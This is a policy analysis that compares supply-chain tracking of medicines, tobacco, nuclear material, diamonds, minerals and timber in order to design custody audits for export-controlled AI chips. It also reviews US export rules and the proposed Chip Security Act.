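Governments track medicines mostly to stop fake or stolen packs from reaching patients. Manufacturers want that too, because a fake costs them a sale and can ruin a brand if it harms someone. Regulators have therefore had less reason to keep the records away from manufacturers.

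The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 relies on companies to exchange records with one another. The manufacturer gives each package its own number. When a wholesaler sells the package to a pharmacy, it also sends an electronic record of the transaction. *FDA Provides a Little Breathing Room for Small Dispensers*, a guide from the wholesaler Morris & Dickson, explains that pharmacies must also be able to verify suspect products electronically, answer other companies' verification requests and trace individual packages. There is no central ledger, so an investigator has to follow a package by asking one company after another.

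The rules on package-level tracing were due to take effect in November 2023. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) delayed enforcement after pharmacy organisations raised concerns, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement*. FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Exemptions* (2024) calls the first delay, to November 2024, a "stabilization period". The FDA then exempted eligible companies for longer. FDA's *Waivers and exemptions beyond stabilization period* gives separate dates for manufacturers, wholesalers and larger pharmacies, and its *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* gives the latest date for small pharmacies.

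| Type of company | End of the exemption |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesalers | 27 August 2025 |
| Larger pharmacies | 27 November 2025 |
| Pharmacies whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians | 27 November 2027 |

The small pharmacies' exemption was due to end in November 2026, but on 6 August the FDA extended it by a year. ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* explains that small pharmacies and the companies that supply them can keep using their current methods until the exemption ends. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) reports that tracing individual packages has been hardest for small pharmacies, which have less money to buy or build the systems. If the FDA grants no further extension, the law will have taken 14 years to come fully into effect.

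The EU chose to check medicines at the end of the supply chain. Under Delegated Regulation 2016/161, which has applied since February 2019, the manufacturer uploads each pack's number to a shared system. The pharmacist scans the pack before dispensing it, and the system marks the number as used. If the same number is scanned again, the system raises an alert, because at least one of the packs may be a copy. Wholesalers scan only higher-risk packs, such as returns. Greece and Italy, which already had their own systems, were allowed to wait until February 2025.

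Organisations representing manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacists run the EU system for verifying medicines, and manufacturers pay for it. National authorities supervise it and can use its data in investigations. The system works reasonably well against fakes, because pharmacists have no reason to dispense them. It isn't designed to find genuine packs that have left the legal market. If a thief exports a box of real medicine, no EU pharmacist scans it, and its number stays unused.

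### How chips differ

For chip tracking, the most important difference from medicines is in what the last holder wants.

| | EU tobacco | US medicines | EU medicines | Restricted chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the identifier | A body each government appoints | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Who keeps the records | Approved storage companies | Each company in the chain | Industry bodies | Nobody, for the whole chain |
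| Last routine check | Before the goods reach a shop | Receipt by the pharmacy | Sale to the patient | None that covers every chip |
| Useful life after that | Days or weeks | Usually weeks or months | Usually weeks or months | Years |
| Does the last holder want a traceable product? | Often doesn't care | Yes | Yes | Not if it is diverting chips |

A pharmacist who finds an unexplained number will probably report it, but a front company would hide it. Under the American medicine model, Company-1 in the Super Micro case would have received perfect records for about $2.5 billion worth of servers, then stopped answering questions. The EU's pharmacy check would not have caught Company-1 either, because its servers were genuine and the buyers in China had no reason to scan them.

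The EU tobacco system would also have failed to track the servers in the Malaysian case, because the smuggler moved the chips after the last delivery that such a system would have recorded. Its last scan is roughly equivalent to recording a server's arrival at a data centre. Stopping there makes sense for cigarettes, which people soon smoke, but a server can be resold for years.

In other ways, chips are much easier to track than cigarettes. If 42 billion illicit cigarettes were a tenth of EU consumption in 2025, people smoked about 19 billion legal packs of 20. If errors and theft left 0.01% of items unaccounted for, that would be 1.9 million packs, too many to investigate one by one, but only 100 out of a million chips. Each chip is also valuable enough to justify an inspection. The European Court of Auditors describes a seizure in Spain in which the packs were worth about €5 each, so an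 inspection costing $3,000 would need to recover roughly 500 packs to pay for itself. The same inspection costs about 6% of the price of one $50,000 chip.

Smugglers also can't replace lost supply by secretly making NVIDIA's latest processors in a warehouse, whereas criminals can set up an illegal cigarette factory and recover the cost within weeks. Almost every smuggled chip must have passed through the legal supply chain, where a registry could have recorded it. The growth in counterfeit cigarettes is therefore a poor guide to how well tracking would work for chips. Replica servers are a different kind of threat, because they are meant to fool an inspector and don't need to run AI models.

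### What a chip scheme could borrow from tobacco

The EU's separation of roles would transfer well to AI chips. BIS, or a body it appoints, could issue the ledger identifiers and compare the number issued with the foundry's output. An independent company could install recording equipment on the test line, as one does in cigarette factories. Cigarette manufacturers can work with a third party's equipment on a fast production line, which supports the proposal to have an auditor record each chip's keys at the packaging plant. BIS would still need the consent of Taiwan and the plant's owner.

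BIS could also copy the tests of independence, but it would need to change the turnover limits. A start-up that only audited chips would earn all its income from the chip industry and fail the EU's 20% limit after its first year, even if it was honest. A large inspection company would pass easily. If importers paid into a common pool and BIS paid the auditors from that pool, BIS could count only the auditors' other income from chip companies towards the limit.

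The advice to reject any system built on industry technology doesn't work for AI chips. Governments could refuse Codentify because other companies could print codes on cigarette packs. But only the chipmaker can put a secret key inside a chip at the design stage, so banning its technology would rule out attestation. A more practical rule would accept the manufacturer's keys but give outsiders the certificate list, the test results and the custody ledger. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence doesn't yet meet that standard. Like Codentify, it is a free tool from the dominant manufacturer. NVIDIA now presents it as a way to support government audits but, unlike the tobacco companies, has not hidden its ownership of the tool.

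The WHO treaty also has a useful rule that doesn't involve codes. Companies must monitor their sales to make sure quantities match demand in the intended market. The rule targets manufacturers that ship far more cigarettes to a small country than its people could smoke. British regulators fined BAT £650,000 in 2014 for oversupplying Belgium, but the penalty later fell to £10,000, which would hardly deter a company of that size.

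The same check would be more precise for chips, because a data centre's floor space and power supply limit how many servers it can run. If Super Micro and NVIDIA had faced a fine for failing to check this, based on the value of the order, their staff would have had a stronger reason to find out before delivery that Flying Tiger's space was too small.

The tobacco and medicine timetables suggest that a chip scheme could take years to cover the whole trade. The EU took five years to get from its directive to the first tracked cigarettes, and ten to cover all tobacco products. A chip scheme could move faster at the factory, where only a few companies are involved. But small firms have caused the longest delay in the American medicine system, and the chip trade has many small resellers. The FDA can give small pharmacies more time at limited risk, since few of them want to sell fake medicine.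 If BIS gave small chip resellers the same four extra years, smugglers would know to buy from them.

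## What do nuclear safeguards and mineral certificates show about chains that cross borders?

A restricted chip usually passes through several countries, and no government has the authority to inspect it in all of them. Other trades have tackled the same problem in two ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, sends inspectors into member countries under treaties to check nuclear material. Diamonds, ores and timber travel with certificates or tags, and most checks are of the paperwork.

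Nuclear inspectors have a good record at the sites they know about, but for decades they missed secret ones. Certificate schemes are weaker because illicit goods can get genuine papers at the start of the chain, and every later check then confirms those papers.

### How nuclear accounts work

In the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to make them and to let the IAEA check. Each government declares its nuclear sites and makes their operators keep accounts of nuclear material. IAEA inspectors then compare the accounts with what they find. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024, about twice as many visits as BIS makes in a year for all the goods it controls.

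Operators keep a separate account for each "material balance area", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines as an area where every transfer in or out can be measured, as can the whole stock when necessary. A large plant may have several, so that a loss in the fuel store isn't hidden in the figures for the process line.

From time to time, the operator takes stock and works out the material unaccounted for (MUF). The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the equation:

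MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the stock at the end. The part in brackets is the stock that should be there according to the records.

Here is an invented balance for a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. It starts the year with 60 kg, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 66 kg:

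(60 + 800 − 790) − 66 = 4 kg

Those 4 kg may never have existed. The plant handles plutonium as liquid and powder, some of it sticks to pipes and filters, and every measurement is slightly off. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1% in the material balance for this kind of plant. If that applies to the 800 kg throughput, the standard deviation is 8 kg, and a gap of 4 kg would not be unusual.

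Unfortunately, 8 kg is also what the IAEA calls a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. If inspectors investigated only gaps above about 13 kg, measurement error alone would trigger an investigation 5% of the time, and a theft of 8 kg would trigger one only 26% of the time. A theft would have to reach about 26 kg to trigger one 95% of the time.

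Taking stock more often helps detect a sudden theft. In a month the plant would handle about 67 kg, and 1% of that is less than 1 kg, so a loss of 8 kg would stand out even after allowing for errors in measuring the stock. But someone who took 0.7 kg every month would have more than 8 kg after a year without any single month looking suspicious. Inspectors therefore also add up the gaps over several periods.

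Chips avoid most of this difficulty. At nuclear sites that hold only separate, identifiable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects the MUF to be exactly zero. A warehouse of servers also holds only separate, identifiable items, so an auditor can rule out measurement error as the explanation for a gap.

A balance of zero still doesn't rule out theft. The IAEA's glossary lists overstating what a plant has shipped or thrown away as one way to conceal it, because this lowers the book figure to match the depleted stock. Recording stolen modules as scrap would hide their loss in the same way.

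### How much, and how soon

The IAEA bases its targets on how much material would be enough for a weapon and how quickly someone could turn it into one. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of it in low enriched uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that critics consider these figures too high, perhaps by a factor of two to eight.

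Making weapon parts takes an estimated seven to ten days from plutonium metal, one to three months from plutonium in used fuel, and up to a year from low enriched uranium. Inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a July letter that the goal for highly enriched uranium is to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month.

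Neither target applies directly to chips. No number of chips corresponds to one bomb, and US export law makes no allowance for a small leak. BIS would still have to choose a number, because the smallest diversion an auditor must be able to detect determines how many servers the auditor has to open. Publishing that number would be better than letting each audit firm pick its own.

A diverted server needs no conversion and works as soon as someone plugs it in. By the IAEA's logic, an auditor would have to detect the diversion before the crate left the country. But late detection is more useful for chips than for nuclear material, because a server that has been in the wrong hands for a month has done only a month's work, while a country that has completed a bomb already has what it wanted. Late detection is especially useful if it stops the next order.

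The IAEA's agreements also cap routine inspections. At a plant handling plutonium, the yearly cap is 30 person-days multiplied by the square root of the plant's stock or throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger, but never less than 450 person-days. For the 800 kg plant above, the cap is about 850 person-days. Six visits a year to a data centre by two specialists, at eight person-days a visit, would take 48 person-days. Some of the difference comes from having to measure powders and liquids, but governments have evidently accepted far more intrusion at a sensitive plant than anyone has proposed for chips.

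### What happens between visits

Inspectors can't remeasure everything on every visit. Once they have verified a container, they seal it or point a camera at it. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recording shows that nobody touched the container, they can rely on the earlier measurement. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge".

Some IAEA seals are wire loops with a unique number and surface markings. Others contain a battery and a circuit that logs each opening and closing, and some of these can report remotely. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, but inspectors then have to measure the contents again.

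The method would suit chips that should stay in place, such as boxed servers in a warehouse, spare modules, or rejects awaiting destruction. Frequent repairs make it less useful in a running data centre.

When inspectors lose track of nuclear material, they have to find it and measure it again, as Iran shows. Its enrichment sites came under military attack in June 2025, and in September the United States told the IAEA's board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the country's highly enriched uranium (*U.S. Statement*, 2025). By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but the IAEA had not restored full inspections (IAEA, 2025). Old recordings cannot establish where the uranium is now. A chip auditor who lost access to a site for six months would likewise have to find and recount the chips, although with individually identified chips the recount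 would give a definite answer.

Another problem is that material may arrive at a fuel factory and leave between inspections. The IAEA addresses this with "mailbox declarations". The operator reports receipts and shipments almost as they happen, before knowing whether an inspector will come, and must hold certain materials for a set time. Inspectors then arrive at random and at short notice, when it is too late for the operator to change a false declaration.

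Chip regulators could copy this rule almost unchanged to catch servers that leave soon after delivery, as the first servers allegedly did in the Taiwanese case. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests a minimum holding period for data centres and storage sites. If every warehouse had to declare each delivery the same day and hold it for, say, five working days, an auditor could reach any shipment before it moved on. The delay would cost honest distributors some money, but much less than a permanent inspector would.

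The IAEA also sometimes inspects several sites at once, because one plant may lend material to another so that inspectors count it twice. This trick is harder with chips that have individual identities, because a borrowed server would have the wrong identity.

### The sites nobody declared

No country is publicly known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's standard treaty agreements, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The inspections may well have deterred such attempts. But while under those agreements, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued weapons by building secret facilities where inspectors were not counting material, and the inspections did not reveal them.

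Iraq came closest to secretly building a nuclear weapon while under safeguards. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that it had nearly succeeded, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors had been visiting. The safeguards agreement gave inspectors very little power to check those neighboring buildings. Its drafters had assumed that national intelligence agencies would find any secret plant, or that most countries couldn't build one.

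The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that countries can choose to sign. It lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for buildings on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust. When they did this at three suspected sites in Iran, they found processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain.

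This stronger system has had no known major failure, but hardly any country has tested it. Iran is the only one known to have pursued a weapon while applying the protocol. Inspectors also rarely find suspicious sites by themselves. The IAEA has investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared facilities in four countries. In three of them, it learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, it had special powers after the war.

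The IAEA openly reports the difference between the two levels of access. In 2024, 137 countries had both agreements. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for 61 it drew that conclusion only about declared material. According to the EU, the agency again withheld the wider conclusion from Ukraine for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some declared material, although they found nothing suspicious.

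Exempting small holders has also weakened nuclear safeguards. Many countries with little or no nuclear material signed a protocol that exempted them from most checks. The IAEA (2025) says it can't verify enough to draw any conclusion where the original version of that protocol still applies. BIS would create the same gap if it exempted companies that own only a few servers.

A chip auditor should be just as careful with words. An auditor who can show that every chip on a company's list is present needs a different kind of evidence to say that the company has no other chips.

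### Why a hidden chip is harder to find

Baker and colleagues likewise treat checking declared data centres and searching for hidden ones as separate tasks. Nuclear inspectors searching for hidden sites can look for the distinctive particles that uranium enrichment scatters, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Wiping the shelves of an office in Johor won't reveal that eight servers spent a year there before being moved.

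As substitutes, the paper suggests using satellites to look for undeclared data centres, tracking purchases of the equipment needed to build them, and sending inspectors to undeclared places to follow up suspicions. These methods might well find a cluster of 50,000 chips, because it would draw a great deal of power and have to shed the heat. They would probably miss the 74 servers that reached China in the Taiwanese case, because a site that size could pass for any small computer room. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images a less robust supplement. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use now, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

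The paper also suggests watching the exits of chip factories, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at three missile plants. About 30 foreign monitors lived beside each plant and checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. This is a poor model for chips because a missile needs a lorry or a railway wagon, while a tray of dies fits in a backpack, so the guards would have to search every employee. American negotiators later dropped the arrangement even for missiles, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Counting dies at the test machine would be cheaper and catch more.

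The paper's overall conclusion is cautiously hopeful. It describes at least five layers of defence against amassing chips at a secret location, and three against tampering with chips at known ones. The proposed system is hypothetical, though, and is meant to catch a government hiding many thousands of chips rather than a small smuggler.

### Diamonds: a certificate, then a promise

Governments launched the Kimberley Process in 2003 to stop rebel groups from funding wars with rough diamonds. Member countries trade rough diamonds only with one another. Each shipment travels in a tamper-resistant container with a numbered certificate from the exporting government. The certificate covers a whole parcel rather than individual stones, and a later exporter may mix stones from several countries in one parcel. After that, nobody can use the certificate to trace a particular diamond to its mine.

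Once diamonds have left the country that mined them, the industry adds its own system of warranties. Each seller states on the invoice that the diamonds are conflict-free, based on its own knowledge or a written guarantee from its supplier. After several sales, a seller's statement may rest only on the previous seller's statement. A chip buyer's signed promise not to resell, such as the one Flying Tiger gave in the Taiwanese case, has the same weakness.

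Members review each other's controls through visits by teams from other governments, the industry and campaign groups. But the teams can visit only if the host agrees, and members decide by consensus, so a government under criticism can help block any action against it.

Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped establish the scheme, left in December 2011. A month earlier, members had agreed to let Zimbabwe export diamonds from the Marange fields, which its army had seized in 2008, killing many people. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebels, so it didn't cover diamonds linked to violence by a government's own soldiers. Global Witness's departure shows what a well-informed critic thought of the scheme, but it doesn't measure how many illicit diamonds got through.

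Trade figures are firmer but hard to interpret. Sierra Leone's official diamond exports grew from around $1 million in 1999 to more than $120 million in 2004, which suggests that many stones had moved from smuggling routes into legal ones. But the country's civil war ended in 2002, and peace alone would have raised legal exports, so the figures can't show how much of the growth came from certificates.

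### Tin, tantalum and tungsten: who attaches the tag?

Tin and tantalum ores have financed armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The two metals' industries set up a scheme called ITSCI to keep such ore out of the legal trade. At an approved mine, a government agent weighs each bag, attaches a numbered tag and records the weight and tag number in a logbook. The ore gets a second tag after a trader processes it. ITSCI compares the records and reports problems.

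The other checkpoint is the smelter. Ore from many mines is melted together there, so nobody can trace the metal afterwards, but there are far fewer smelters than mines or electronics factories. Auditors visit the smelters to check where they bought their ore and whether the quantities make sense. Electronics brands can then buy from smelters that have passed. Chips also pass through relatively few fabrication and packaging plants, and they are easier to trace than metal because each chip remains identifiable afterwards.

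A smelter's auditor sees tags and paperwork from mines hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. If an agent has put a genuine tag on a smuggled bag, the bag will look legitimate at every later stage. In 2022, Global Witness alleged that this was happening on a large scale. It reported that agents were tagging ore from unapproved mines, some under militia control, and that the tagged quantities in one part of South Kivu far exceeded what the approved mines nearby could have produced.

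ITSCI disputed the findings and denied facilitating deliberate misuse of its system. Neither the campaign group's allegations nor ITSCI's denial is an independent measurement of how much tagged ore was smuggled. The group's method is useful whoever is right, because comparing a mine's declared output with what it could physically dig doesn't require trusting the tags. Auditors can check a chip order the same way, against the buyer's floor space and power supply.

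### Timber: why one company's books are not enough

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has one certificate for forests and another for the companies that trade in their wood. A sawmill, a furniture maker and a wholesaler each need a custody certificate to sell wood as FSC-certified. Each company hires an accredited certification firm, which normally audits it once a year and checks that it doesn't sell more certified wood than it buys.

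The weakness is that each auditor examines only one company. Suppose a sawmill buys 100 cubic metres of certified wood and sells 150 as certified, 75 to each of two customers. It shows its auditor invoices for only 50 to each customer. Each customer's auditor sees a purchase of 75 from a certified supplier, so it has no reason to object. All three companies pass, although 50 cubic metres of uncertified wood have entered the chain.

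To close this gap, the FSC introduced "transaction verification", which compares the volumes that sellers and buyers have recorded for the same trade. In the example, it would reveal the mismatch between 50 and 75. Companies must supply the data on request. But the FSC has concentrated these checks on supply chains where it suspects fraud and doesn't routinely match every sale, so fraud elsewhere may still go unnoticed.

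Nuclear accounting has long had the same safeguard. If one plant ships a drum recorded as 100 kg and the next measures 95 kg, the accounts must show the 5 kg as a shipper/receiver difference. For chips, a ledger in which both sides confirm every transfer would show such mismatches for all sales from the start. Building that in would be much cheaper than adding it after a scandal, as the FSC had to.

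Cross-checking still fails when the partners collude, as a sawmill and a wholesaler with the same owner might, and then only a physical count will help.

### What separates the stronger schemes

| | Nuclear material | Diamonds | Tin, tantalum, tungsten | Timber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of access | Treaty right to declared sites, and to almost any site under the Additional Protocol | Review visits need the host's agreement | Agents at mines, auditors at smelters that take part | Auditors whom the company hires |
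| Surprise visits | Some, at random or with a few hours' notice | Not part of peer review | Limited | Possible, but the yearly audit is normally planned |
| Comparison between holders | Routine | National trade statistics | Mine and trader tag records | Selected supply chains |
| First entry into the chain | Declared by governments; mines are largely outside the accounts | Controlled by the mining country's government | Depends on the agent with the tags | Depends on the forest audit |
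| Result of a bad finding | Report to the UN Security Council | Suspension, if members agree | Loss of tags or buyers | Loss of the certificate |

Access to sites matters most when someone is hiding things. Iraq's secret programme went undetected through years of competent accounting, and the IAEA's main reform was to gain access to more places rather than to improve the accounting. The change was slow because every country had to ratify it separately, and some still haven't. A chip scheme should therefore write access to a buyer's other premises into the first licence. If auditors can enter only the declared address, a buyer who diverts servers will store them elsewhere.

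Surprise inspections are less useful than they might seem if the inspector has nothing to compare the stock with. An inspector who visits a sawmill at random may find certified wood but cannot tell whether the amount is right. The visit is much more effective when the operator has already declared a figure, as with the mailbox declarations, and its trading partners have recorded theirs.

Chips have their clearest advantage over minerals at the first ledger entry. An agent in South Kivu may face hundreds of miners with identical bags. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear dual-use goods that exporting countries control has six to 59 manufacturers. The ITSCI allegations are therefore a weaker warning for new chips than for existing stock, which would be entered based on its owners' declarations.

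Even the nuclear system's enforcement is weaker than it looks. The IAEA can report a country to the Security Council, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalties, and other governments decide what to do. The agency also doesn't report every anomaly. Its most useful principle is that it can report a country when it can't verify that no material has been diverted, even without proof of diversion. A refusal to let inspectors in has been enough.

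Under the nuclear principle, a data centre that turned an auditor away, or couldn't produce 100 of its chips, would get no more chips until someone had accounted for the ones it had already received. BIS has not treated its own inconclusive checks that way, since it left some companies it couldn't verify off its watch list.

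## What legal powers would a scheme need, and who objects?

Existing US law is strong enough to start auditing licensed exports, but not to support a record that runs from the fabrication plant to the last owner. BIS can refuse a buyer's next licence if the buyer turns an auditor away, but it can't order a data centre in Malaysia to admit one, and many lawful sales need no licence. A bill that Congress was close to passing in early December 2026 would supply some of the missing powers, and other governments would have to supply the rest.

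### What BIS can do now

BIS gets most of its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As BIS describes it, the Act covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. It lets BIS require licences for them and take any other necessary action that no other law prohibits, usually without asking for public comment first. BIS has already used this authority to require private laboratories to test chips, so requiring private auditors would be a fairly small step.

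Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists the tools BIS and prosecutors use to investigate violations, including end-use checks, cargo detentions at ports, document subpoenas, staff interviews and sometimes the copying of whole computer systems.

| Power | What BIS has now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners register chips | Licence files, and monthly reports on some sales | A duty to register every chip and each later owner |
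| Enter sites abroad | End-use checks with local cooperation, and any access the buyer promises | A right of entry that binds landlords, later owners and unlicensed buyers |
| See customer data | Questions in licence applications, and checks that exporters must make | Clear authority over companies that only rent out computing power |
| Compel reports | Licence conditions and subpoenas | A standing duty to report losses and failed checks |
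| Punish the holder | Fines, prosecution, loss of export rights | A way to collect from a foreign shell company |
| Punish the auditor | Penalties for false statements to BIS, and a precedent for removing testing labs | Accreditation rules, and a penalty for careless work |

The penalties work best on companies with something to lose. In July 2025, a leading American supplier of chip-design software agreed to a $95 million administrative penalty over illegal exports to a Chinese organisation. By contrast, the founders of ALX Solutions, a California company, set it up 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips they allegedly smuggled, and a company like that can close quickly.

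An auditor doesn't need a power of search if the buyer has agreed to visits. Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators and their suppliers to write audit rights into their contracts, along with a duty to cooperate with end-use checks. BIS could make such a contract a condition of the licence. The contract would have to bind the landlord too, because a cloud company can't let an auditor into a building it doesn't control. Each buyer would also have to include the same terms when reselling the chips, because the auditor's right of entry would end at the first resale that left them out.

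### What laboratories test under the January rule

The January 2026 rule on exports to China shows how BIS makes private inspection a condition of a licence. It covers NVIDIA's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. Before each shipment leaves the United States, a laboratory must confirm that the chips do not exceed what the exporter stated for processing performance, memory bandwidth, the speed of connections to other chips, and the amount of memory packaged with the processor. The lab can test a representative sample instead of every chip if it chooses the sample itself.

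This would catch a more advanced chip with an H200 label, if that chip were in the sample. But it isn't a custody audit, because the lab's certificate covers only the chips' performance. The certificate would still be accurate if a buyer in Beijing passed 500 of the chips to a military institute a month later.

The lab must be headquartered in the United States, have no financial stake in any party to the sale, and gain nothing from the export except its fee. But the exporter chooses the lab and receives its certificate before BIS does. This leaves the lab under the commercial pressure that made Gujarat's pollution auditors lenient, although a chip's performance is easier to recheck than past pollution levels.

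BIS can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use the lab then lose the more favourable licence review until they name another lab, so they have a reason to avoid labs that BIS distrusts. A custody scheme could copy this power, but it should require BIS to give reasons and allow an appeal. Otherwise an auditor might hesitate to report something that would embarrass BIS, such as a diversion by a buyer that BIS had approved.

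Other conditions in the rule relate more closely to custody. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and list any customers from China, Russia and six other places who will use the chips remotely. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant facts by whatever methods it considers appropriate, which could include an auditor's visit if the buyer and the Chinese authorities allowed it. There may be few chips to inspect, though, since NVIDIA has told investors that it has stopped selling licensed H200s, according to the journalist Eastland.

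### What the November rule covers

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further by regulating what happens to chips after delivery. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will rent Chinese companies computing power above a limit equivalent to about 750 H100s. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Holland & Knight notes that sites operating as a single pool count together, so a data-centre company can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips between buildings.

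The duty also applies to whoever holds the chips. If a data centre starts serving such customers above the limit after the chips arrive, the holder needs a licence even if it had no part in the original sale, as Morrison Foerster explains. A custody scheme needs the same rule, since a chip may have several owners. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

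Exporters must also find out how a data centre checks its customers and whether any have Chinese owners. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a data centre's refusal to answer as a red flag that the exporter must resolve. Holland & Knight reads the rule more strictly, saying a refusal creates a presumption that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. On either reading, an exporter can't safely ship until the data centre answers.

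BIS may not have the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to say its regulations did not cover renting out computing power. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it regulate such rentals. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law.

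Counting chips has a firmer legal basis, because the chips themselves are clearly under US export control. An auditor who demanded a cloud company's customer list might be relying on the disputed part of the rule, unless the company had agreed to share the list as a condition of its licence.

The rule singles out five countries for their diversion risk, including Malaysia and Singapore. Companies there with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement only if their suppliers file monthly reports, which must give the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. These reports would contain most of the information a custody record needs, but National Law Review's list of the required details doesn't include serial numbers. Without them, BIS could learn that a company had received 1,000 chips in March but not whether the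 1,000 in its racks in June were the same ones.

Separate rules apply to the United Arab Emirates. Exports there need a licence unless everyone involved is on a preapproved list, according to Holland & Knight. Earlier, in July 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reported a measure to let the Emirati government obtain AI chips and other sensitive technology without a licence. For buyers like these, BIS would have to make audits a condition of staying on the list.

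The rule also requires chip plants and packaging companies to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips, wherever they are going, if the chips' designer has neither "approved" nor "authorised" status. Companies in Israel, for example, can't become authorised designers and must apply for approval. BIS already decides such applications through its End-user Review Committee, which gives it some experience of vetting private companies. But the rule is meant to stop banned companies from having chips made under another name, and it doesn't require a plant to account for the dies it makes for an approved designer.

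The November rule adds no licence requirement for Taiwan. Flying Tiger, the Taiwanese company that allegedly sent 74 servers to China, ordered them for a data centre in Taiwan, so BIS would have had no obvious licence to attach an audit to. The rule does let BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence to supply a particular buyer or destination if BIS sees an unacceptable risk. But BIS could use that power against a buyer like Flying Tiger only if it were suspicious before the sale.

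### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would fill several of these gaps. It would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). On 4 December 2026, Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package with minimal changes, but they had not yet released the package and Congress still had to vote on it.

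An earlier version of the bill sets less definite duties than the news reports suggest. In June, Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the bill to the House's defence legislation. The text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent abroad. The mechanism can be a periodic on-site audit or inventory, a regular statement from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips, or location verification by signal delay, so it doesn't have to be in the chip. Commerce can choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

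BIS, which is part of Commerce, could therefore send auditors to buyers in Malaysia and accept signed statements from American cloud companies. The clause on audits doesn't specify who must carry them out. Unless BIS's own rule required an independent auditor, a chipmaker might audit its own customers.

Huizenga's text would also let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and compel anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips to supply that information. These powers would give a chip registry a clear legal basis, and they are probably the most useful part of the bill for a custody auditor.

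The reporting duty appears to have become weaker. An earlier version, published in August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025), required licence holders to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Under the June 2026 version, Commerce "may" require companies to report when a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. If the final text keeps that wording, companies will have to report a missing chip only if Commerce decides to require it.

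The June version would also leave the record incomplete because it doesn't direct Commerce to apply the security requirements to companies that make chips but don't design them, such as TSMC, or to any chips inside the United States. Smugglers have allegedly used American warehouses to disguise chips. Morrison Foerster reports on a case that the Department of Justice announced in December 2025, in which a network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. The network used buyers who posed as the real customers, and workers in the warehouses put a fictitious brand on the chips and described them as "adapters". A record that began at the border might have started with the false label.

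The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more staff, at a total cost of $12 million by 2031. That is within the six to 14 people Grunewald and Aarne suggested for their audit programme, but the ten would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The estimate lists no staff to follow up auditors' findings.

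### Choosing a licence, an exception or a statute

A licence condition is the quickest way to impose audits. Because exporters have no right to expect approval, the Congressional Budget Office doesn't count new licence conditions as a mandate on business. BIS could start with new applications for the five high-risk countries and require each applicant to name an accredited auditor and agree to unannounced visits. The condition wouldn't cover buyers who don't need a licence.

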